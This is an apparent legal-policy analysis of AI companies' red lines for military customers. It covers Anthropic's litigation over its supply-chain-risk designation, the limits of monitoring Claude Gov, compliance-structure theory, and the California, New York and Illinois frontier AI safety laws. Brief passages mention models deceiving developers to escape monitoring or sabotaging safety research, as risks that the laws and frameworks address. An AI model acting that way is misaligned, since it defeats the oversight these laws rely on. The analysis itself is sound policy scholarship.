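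The public waited even longer for the legal reasoning. Several of the early opinions were still secret in July 2009, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), and the Archive was suing for them. The DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, announced a fuller version of the inspectors general's report only after *The New York Times* sued for it.

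Part of the correction was to change the law to fit the practice. The Offices of Inspectors General concluded that Congress's 2008 amendments to FISA gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the interceptions he acknowledged. A licence for "all lawful purposes" would have expanded with the new statute. A licence that held the government to FISA as it stood in 2001 would have kept the old limit, but the government's lawyers had already interpreted that limit in 2001 so that it did not prevent the interceptions.

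Officials were able to resist in 2004 because the programme needed their signatures or their staff. The NSA alone eventually cleared 1,936 of its own people to work on the programme or know about it. LawAI argues that this dependence on people is one of the main checks on the executive, since soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and can face prosecution if they break it. To replace that check as AI takes over their work, LawAI proposes that Congress vote on each high-risk government use of AI, including domestic intelligence analysis, before it begins.

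A public vote would give Congress far more control than it had after 2001. NSA directors briefed members of Congress and their staff about 49 times before the programme ended, and Michael Hayden, who ran the agency when the programme began, recalled that nobody ever suggested stopping it. Members who attended a 2004 briefing later disputed Gonzales's claim that they had agreed the programme should continue. Because the briefing was secret, voters could not judge who was right.

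## Whether explicit prohibitions bind more than "all lawful uses"

For about two years, Anthropic's terms for the military banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". If explicit prohibitions like these do nothing in practice, OpenAI and Google lost little by accepting an all-lawful-uses clause.

### Two bans that Anthropic could not police

As written, both bans went further than the law. Suppose a defence agency uses Claude for the protest ranking of five million people. Its lawyers may find a way to call this lawful, and under an all-lawful-uses clause their opinion would probably be enough to permit it. Anthropic's terms would still prohibit the ranking, because it is mass surveillance even if it is lawful.

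But Anthropic would probably never have heard of the ranking. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the technical facts in its August judgment, and the government did not dispute them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for prompts. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's prompts. The company can change a delivered model's behavior only by training a replacement.

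Anthropic also depended partly on other companies to hold the military to its bans. The department often used Claude Gov through those companies' platforms, and the companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave a different impression by stressing that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". The two accounts are compatible, because the other court was describing the bans, which were promises that customers made, and the D.C. Circuit was describing Claude's refusals. Those refusals come from training that aims to give Claude general values, including respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Claude might have refused the protest ranking because of those values, but it might equally have done the work, and Anthropic would not have known either way.

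On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but this is apparently the questioning that Michael complained about in his memorandum. A supplier that cannot see any records has few ways to check whether a ban is being followed except to ask, and here asking counted against Anthropic.

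The same problem arose in the war against Iran. Claude was reportedly running in the Maven targeting system when a US strike hit the school in Minab. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. If a person did make the decision, the strike did not breach the ban on autonomous warfare. But Amodei could only describe how the system was supposed to work, so Anthropic could not tell whether the military was keeping its promise.

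### Who could act on a breach

If the agency runs the protest ranking on Claude despite the ban and somebody finds out, American law offers several possible responses, but most do not apply to the agency.

| Response | Who can start it | What it needs | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | The supplier | A breach, and a right to stop supplying | The department |
| Damages | The supplier | A contract with the government, a breach and a provable loss | The department, for money only |
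| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a private person suing on the government's behalf | A knowingly false claim for federal money | The supplier |
| Consumer protection law | Regulators and, in many states, customers | A misleading promise that mattered to buyers | The supplier |
| Securities law | Regulators and investors | A false statement that mattered to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | The supplier |
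| Whistleblowing | Soldiers, officials and employees | Knowledge of the use, and someone with clearance to tell | Either |
| Records request | Anyone | A document that the agency may not withhold | The department |

The wording of the contract matters most for the first two. Under Anthropic's ban, the company would have to prove that the ranking took place and that it was mass surveillance of Americans, but not that it was illegal. An explicit ban can still leave room for argument, since "mass" has no obvious threshold, though five million people would exceed any plausible one.

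A supplier may not be free to end the contract, even though that sounds like the strongest response. In ordinary federal purchases, the standard disputes clause generally requires a contractor to keep working until the dispute is over. Under an "other transaction" agreement like Anthropic's, the supplier's right to leave depends on what it negotiated. Anthropic also could not have switched off the copy of Claude that the department was already running.

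The company could still withhold its next model. That is a serious threat when models improve every few months, and the appeals court judges recognised this. Bot Mutiny quotes them as writing that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The threat weakens once a rival's model is just as good.

A suit for damages would be harder. A supplier whose model reaches the military only through another company usually has no contract with the government to sue on, although Anthropic also had a direct agreement. The courts that hear these claims can generally award money but cannot order the government to stop its conduct. Anthropic would also have to show that the ranking had caused it a loss.

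The evidence might be secret too. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two manufacturers had been fighting the government for two decades over a cancelled stealth aircraft. They said the Navy had withheld information they needed, and the government replied that no court could examine this without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court granted neither side relief, so the manufacturers kept about $1.35 billion that the Navy wanted back but could not recover the $1.2 billion they were claiming. A supplier suing over secret misuse of its model would be worse off than the manufacturers, because it would be the only side asking for money.

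The False Claims Act punishes people who cheat the government, so it can't be used against the agency. It could apply to a supplier that billed the department for a model with working safeguards after quietly turning them off. An employee who knew could sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. But in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the broken requirement must have been material to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew the safeguards were off and paid anyway, as a department that wants fewer refusals from the model might well do, a court would take that as strong evidence that the safeguards were not material.

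Consumer protection and securities law apply to what companies tell the public. They could matter for red lines because a company can break a public promise without breaking any contract. The closest precedent is probably *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which a Californian sued Nike over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's supreme court let the case go ahead, ruling that such statements could count as advertising, and Nike settled the following year. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the same California laws have had to show that they lost money or property.

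If Anthropic had secretly waived its surveillance ban for the agency while still advertising it, customers who paid for Claude or investors who bought shares because of the ban might have a claim. They probably would not have one if the agency had broken the ban without Anthropic's knowledge, because the company would have told the truth about its terms. These laws pose the greatest risk to a company whose public red line is broader than its contract. A specific red line also creates more risk for a company than a vague one, because courts tend to find that no reasonable buyer or investor relies on general talk of responsibility.

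Whistleblowers are more likely than lawyers to reveal a secret breach, but an explicit ban may leave them with less legal protection than an all-lawful-uses clause would. Federal law protects a defence contractor's employees if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress. These include violations of law connected with a contract, gross waste and abuse of authority, but do not clearly include breaking a private promise. An engineer who saw the protest ranking would easily recognise a breach of Anthropic's ban, but if the ranking was lawful, she might not be protected when she reported it. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, she would be better protected because every breach is by definition a violation of law. But she would first have to work out that the ranking was illegal, even though the agency's lawyers had said it was lawful.

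A records request is much more likely to produce a contract than a log of who asked Claude to do what. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, which can withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information. The Intercept had to sue to get even redacted agreements. If a journalist does obtain a contract, she can compare an explicit ban with what the company told the public, which is difficult with a clause that only says "lawful".

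Almost all of these responses depend on somebody learning about the ranking. Claude Gov's own monitor may have been the most useful tool for that. Someone on the government's side can presumably read its risk scores, which Anthropic cannot. If the contract had let an inspector general or an auditor with a security clearance review those scores, the bans would have been more likely to work than any lawsuit could make them.

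### What refusing cost Anthropic

A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying from it. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, notes that the department did not wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. His February 27 post went further than either statute, forbidding every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

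Civilian agencies followed the president's order within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, Veterans Affairs suspended access, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything". One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, despite having a multi-million-dollar contract with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

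The company sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and one of the designations, but left the department free to choose other suppliers. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI in wartime.

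The injunction seems to have spared Anthropic the worst consequences. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, in the spring. But the injunction did not stop the department from replacing Claude.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. The statute before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. She ruled on August 27 that Anthropic did not fit this definition and the designation was arbitrary. The statute before the D.C. Circuit, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function.

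On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this wider definition does not require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority found the definition met because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude in ways that make it refuse some tasks. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the statute she had applied.

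Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness. She argued in her opinion that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only subversive or deceptive conduct. In her view, the act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

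Henderson's reading seems more natural. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and a definition that covers every developer does little to identify a risky supplier. OpenAI, with its updatable classifiers, would arguably fit the majority's definition better than Anthropic. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" and did not attach "maliciously" to every verb. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own statements describe different threats.

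The courts also disagreed about the facts, which affects whether the bans had any force. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed to Hegseth's attacks on its "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and to Michael's complaints about the press. The department had worked under the same restrictions for two years and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance in that time. She also noted the government's argument that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. In her view, the government thereby conceded that accepting the department's terms would not have saved the company.

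The D.C. Circuit majority, whose reasoning is reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. The majority reasoned that the department had kept negotiating even though Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and Amodei had published a long essay on the subject in January. In the majority's account, the department acted only when Amodei refused a term it considered "essential to national security". Henderson did not reach this question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

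Both courts relied on the timing, but it cannot show whether the department was responding to the refusal or to the criticism. Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the final refusal and the sharpest public criticism, and the department acted the next day.

Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, including those that have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse expects it to grant the petition, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 act stands in the meantime.

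### What the department's reaction says about the bans

One reason to think the bans had force is that the department fought them so hard. It gave up a model that Hegseth praised, spent months replacing it and defended the decision in two courts. If its officials had meant to ignore the bans, they could have left them in the contract, since Anthropic could not have seen what they did. Their resistance suggests that they expected to keep the promise or to suffer for breaking it. Michael's own account of the negotiations supports this. He complained about having to telephone Anthropic for an exception, which would not have worried him if he had planned to ignore the bans.

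This seems right, though incomplete. Most parties to a contract obey it without being sued, and military lawyers read contracts. An explicit ban gives an honest official a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the Constitution.

But the department's reaction is weaker evidence than it looks. Hegseth's January order required every supplier to allow "any lawful use", so the department was defending a general policy and may have had no particular plan for surveillance or weapons. If Lin is right about its motives, the punishment was severe more because of the publicity than because of the terms. The undisputed facts in her judgment also include no operation that either ban stopped in the two years before the dispute. The bans may have quietly deterred some uses, or the department may not have wanted to do anything they covered.

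Anthropic had only a limited view of what the military was doing with Claude, so its real power seems to have been the right to refuse a new contract and say publicly why, which it could do without knowing more. The dispute made the gap in surveillance law a public issue. OpenAI added its wording on purchased data within days, under criticism that it would hardly have faced otherwise, and senators then wrote some of the same limits into bills.

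The refusal did not, however, prevent the department from using AI for the two disputed purposes. The department replaced Claude with models that it may use for anything lawful, so the bans restrict none of its new work.

The September ruling makes both parts of this power riskier to use. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. A company could still ask for an explicit prohibition and accept a refusal in private, but the public would not learn what the company had wanted to forbid, and the department would have little reason to agree.

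## Whether the research on compliance structures applies to AI companies

A developer that has accepted an all-lawful-uses clause can still point to its own safeguards and staff when people ask what it refuses to allow, as OpenAI does when it cites its classifiers and its engineers with clearances. Edelman found that judges came to accept employers' procedures as proof of compliance, which is a reason to be wary of such answers. But she studied American workplaces, and the problem could be smaller or larger at a company that sells AI to the military.

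### Each step of the theory, and the evidence for it in AI

Each step of Edelman's theory has a plausible counterpart in AI, as does Waldman's suggestion that legislators may copy compliance structures into new statutes, but the evidence is uneven.

| Step | Candidate in AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The law is vague | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons; a duty to describe how a company "approaches" risk | Good, because the texts are public |
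| Staff interpret the law | Ethics, safety and policy teams | Some, mostly indirect, from interviews |
| Staff build structures that signal compliance | Release reviews, published safety plans, review boards, classifiers | The structures exist, but how many are only symbolic is unknown |
| Business aims replace the law's aims | Staff present harm to the public as a legal or product risk | Some, from interviews |
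| Legislators adopt the structures | State laws that require published safety plans | Good, because the laws cite industry practice |
| Courts or regulators accept the structures as proof | Judges, state attorneys general, inspectors general | None yet, so this step is conjecture |

Classifiers fit the theory less well than the other structures, because a classifier can block a request, while an anti-discrimination policy cannot physically stop a manager from discriminating. Anyone with access can also test a classifier by sending requests it should block. It becomes symbolic only if the company sets it so loosely that it blocks almost nothing and outsiders cannot find out. A review board is closer to Edelman's examples, because its value depends on whether it can delay a product the company wants to sell.

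### What ethics staff at eight companies could change

The most detailed evidence on the middle steps is now more than three years old. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. The interviewees worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, and most were engineers, product managers or researchers. Five of the companies sold mainly to other businesses, and three ran social media platforms.

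The companies with the most mature practices had built ethics reviews into their product launches. Product teams had to hand over risk assessments and test results, and some senior leaders read these closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. But the ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One scientist, who joined a high-priority project three months before launch, summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Another interviewee's team had added a fairness measure to the company's standard testing platform, and found that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

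To win arguments, ethics staff presented problems as legal risks, product defects or looming scandals. Legal risk worked best. One interviewee said that a lawyer who calls something a regulatory requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Work that fitted none of these descriptions rarely went ahead. According to a manager who worked on fairness, if a fix hurt the product and the problem posed no legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". A few interviewees complained that compliance left their teams little time for other work, such as explaining AI decisions to users.

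This is close to what Edelman called managerialisation, but it also shows why law matters, because a clear legal duty gave otherwise weak staff power over strong product teams. A red line backed by neither a statute nor a contract is the kind of commitment these interviewees found hardest to defend.

Ahlawat and colleagues go further and say it is "clear that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity", but their interviews don't establish that much. They chose not to recruit the companies' legal and policy teams, the people most likely to interpret the law. They rely on Waldman's work on privacy for how courts and regulators respond. The study also predates the state laws on AI safety and does not cover military customers.

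Newer work has added more theory than data. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests why people might accept a structure without checking it. The paper separates the form of law, such as published rules and consistent procedures, from its substance, which includes public authorship and a real chance to challenge decisions. It cites a finding by Fu, Xu and Zhang that legal form alone made people in China see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which AI companies could gain the same benefit by publishing rules that do not constrain them. The proposed remedies include plain explanations of the rules and impartial review of decisions. But Abiri has no data on AI companies, and public trust in a procedure is different from a judge's acceptance of it as proof of compliance.

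Burnat and Davidson (2026) report in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that Wang and colleagues (2025) found widespread partial compliance with the voluntary commitments leading AI developers had made to the White House, and that some companies used marketing as their reporting. This supports the idea of a gap between compliance structures and conduct, but it doesn't show how a court would treat that gap.

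### When the customer also writes the rules

The employers in Edelman's research were subject to a law that Congress had written and judges applied. The Department of War, by contrast, writes many of the rules on its own use of AI, and its lawyers interpret them. If organisations shape what counts as lawful, the department probably does so more than the AI companies that supply it.

The department and its supplier may also decide together what a legal standard means, without either intending to weaken it. For example, the department's lawyers might accept an officer's click on the supplier's screen as the "appropriate" human judgement that Directive 3000.09 requires, and the supplier might set its classifiers to treat a click as human control. If a senator asked about oversight, the department would cite the supplier's safeguards, and the supplier would cite the department's legal review.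 This example follows Edelman's theory, but no public evidence shows that it has happened.

Edelman's last step also requires lawsuits. She and her colleagues could sample plenty of court opinions because an employee who loses a promotion knows it and can sue. The people on a secret ranking of protesters don't know it exists, so very few disputes over military uses of AI are likely to reach a judge. If anyone accepts a procedure as proof of compliance, it will more often be an inspector general, a congressional committee or the department's own general counsel. These reviewers publish less than courts do, so the process would be hard to study.

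The Anthropic rulings do not test the theory, because neither court had to decide whether a safety procedure proved compliance. When judges defer to the executive on national security, they do so for other reasons, because they think officials know more about a threat or that the Constitution leaves the decision to the executive.

AI companies also seem to influence the law faster than employers did. Employers' grievance procedures became part of a legal test about 35 years after the Civil Rights Act. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. Two years later, California passed a law requiring large developers to have such plans.

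### State laws that enforce a company's own safety plan

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the clearest example of a statute built from industry practice. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". The legislature thought that not every developer reported enough, so it made the frameworks compulsory. A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, but can do so by including the same information in a system card, the document that companies already release with their models.

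The framework duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it prevents theft of its models. The law does not specify any threshold for danger or any safeguard. An analysis by the California Legislature described the bill as "a very light-touch approach" and much narrower than one the governor had vetoed in 2024.

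New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that California and New York require identical frameworks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states.

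| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who checks | Attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | An independent auditor each year; attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If the company changes its framework | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |

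In California, only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* puts the maximum in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company with billions in revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the fine.

New York's law may turn out stricter than California's. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk (New York State Senate, 2026), while California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. New York's new office can also make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and might use that power to demand more specific frameworks, although a company could argue that the statute leaves the content to developers.

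### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke California law.

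OpenAI denied this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports its argument that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked such autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

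OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted its unclear wording and decided whether the facts met it. Whether this becomes legal endogeneity in Edelman's full sense depends on whether the state defers to OpenAI's compliance structure. The attorney general would be deferring if he or she accepted the advisory group's approval as proof of compliance, without reading the framework independently and asking what the tests could show. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

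SB 53 gives some help to an attorney general who wants to examine a company's compliance closely. It excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds. It contains no such excuse for failing to follow the framework, so an honest misreading would not necessarily protect OpenAI. Even without a lawsuit, the law allowed the Midas Project to allege a violation of state law, where earlier it could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise.

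### When a company rewrites its promise

Suppose two developers publish frameworks. The first promises that outside experts will spend 30 days before each release trying to make the new model help with a biological weapon. The second promises outside testing "where appropriate". Both then release a model after one week of testing. The first has broken the law, while the second probably hasn't.

The first company's lawyers can fix this by copying the second company's wording, which the law allows at any time. The company must publish the new framework and a justification, but nobody has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification beyond its general ban on misleading statements. Because the company has 30 days to publish, the public might learn of the change only after the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as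 "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

The framework laws therefore make a company's promises legally binding, but they also let the company decide what those promises are. While a specific promise stands, it can forbid something that would otherwise be lawful, and the attorney general can enforce it. But the company is free to withdraw it. The laws also give a careful company a reason to promise less.

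Publicity has the opposite effect. A company that loosens its framework has to justify the change publicly to journalists, competitors and its own staff, who can challenge its reasons. Bamberger and Mulligan found that such outside attention helped privacy officers argue for more than the legal minimum. It may be enough to prevent an embarrassing retreat, but it is less likely to prevent a gradual move towards wording that nobody could breach, since each small change would attract little notice.

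### Whether audits and incident reports break the loop

Illinois has gone furthest in checking companies' claims about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the state's audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The engrossed bill, which predates the text the governor signed, lets the auditor see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Under the same bill, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These terms are much stronger than those of the privacy assessments Waldman criticised, which relied on companies' own assertions.

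The auditor must also assess whether the company has appointed senior staff to carry out its duties and given them real power. This requirement fits the research on diversity programmes, in which structures worked better when specific people were responsible for results.

However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the company has complied with the act, which mostly requires the company to follow its own framework, so a company with an empty framework could pass. The company also chooses the auditor, may restrict note-taking and can redact the copy of the report it sends to the state. A judge might later defer to the audit, as with other compliance structures, and treat a clean report as proof that the company was careful.

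Burnat and Davidson's mathematical model helps to show what an audit has to do. In it, a vendor decides how much effort *e* to put into reducing harm. The probability of harm is a starting risk θ minus that effort. A regulator can punish the vendor only when evidence turns up, and the probability of that is

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

where *t* is how open the system is to inspection, *m* is how closely the customer monitors it, and α and β measure how much each reveals. The vendor then chooses

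e = (λF / k)(H + Δ),

up to the point where no risk remains. Here λF is the size of the penalty and *k* is the cost of effort. *H* is the vendor's exposure to punishment through ordinary evidence, allowing for the fact that customers monitor a safer system less. Δ is the extra exposure that independent audits create.

In the worked example, the starting risk is 0.6, the law requires openness of 0.2, and the other constants equal 1. The vendor provides exactly the required openness. If switching suppliers would be very costly, the customer's complaints carry little weight, so the customer barely monitors the vendor and the risk falls only to 0.37. Cheaper switching lowers the risk to 0.27. When Burnat and Davidson add strong independent audits, it falls to zero. They call the first kind of outcome "proxy compliance" because the vendor meets every visible requirement but does less than it should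 about the harm.

The customer in the model monitors because it suffers a loss when harm occurs. A military customer that wants to rank protesters does not count the ranking as a harm to itself. If the customer's loss is set to zero in the same equations, it stops monitoring and the vendor's effort falls to about 0.18, which leaves a risk of 0.42. An audit term of 0.42 would remove the remaining risk, so audits matter most where the customer has no reason to monitor.

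These figures illustrate how the parts interact and are not estimates for any real company. In the model, an audit exposes the vendor to punishment for the harm that remains, whereas an Illinois audit exposes it to punishment for departing from its own plan, which is a weaker incentive if the plan is vague. An audit would break the loop only if the auditor tested whether the safeguards work, using a standard that the company did not write.

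Incident reports start from what happened rather than from what the company wrote. A well-kept framework cannot hide that a model helped cause mass casualties. The laws also cover some events in which nobody gets hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A series of such reports could show a regulator that a framework works badly even though it looks good.

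But the developer usually has to recognise the incident and decide it meets the definition. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will see only combined, anonymous figures. Burnat and Davidson also consider liability for the harm itself, which does not depend on detecting a broken rule. SB 53 penalises companies for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their frameworks, but not for the harm itself.

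### What the state laws leave to the federal government

None of this does much to enforce the red lines that companies announced for the military. The frameworks cover catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways. The list doesn't include mass surveillance, but it might cover an autonomous weapon, because it includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a person did it.

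However, all three laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A state attorney general who wanted to apply them to a military operation would first have to show that the operation was illegal, when the department's lawyers had taken the view that it was legal. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a developer's framework ruled out a use that its contract with the department required it to support, the contract would prevail.
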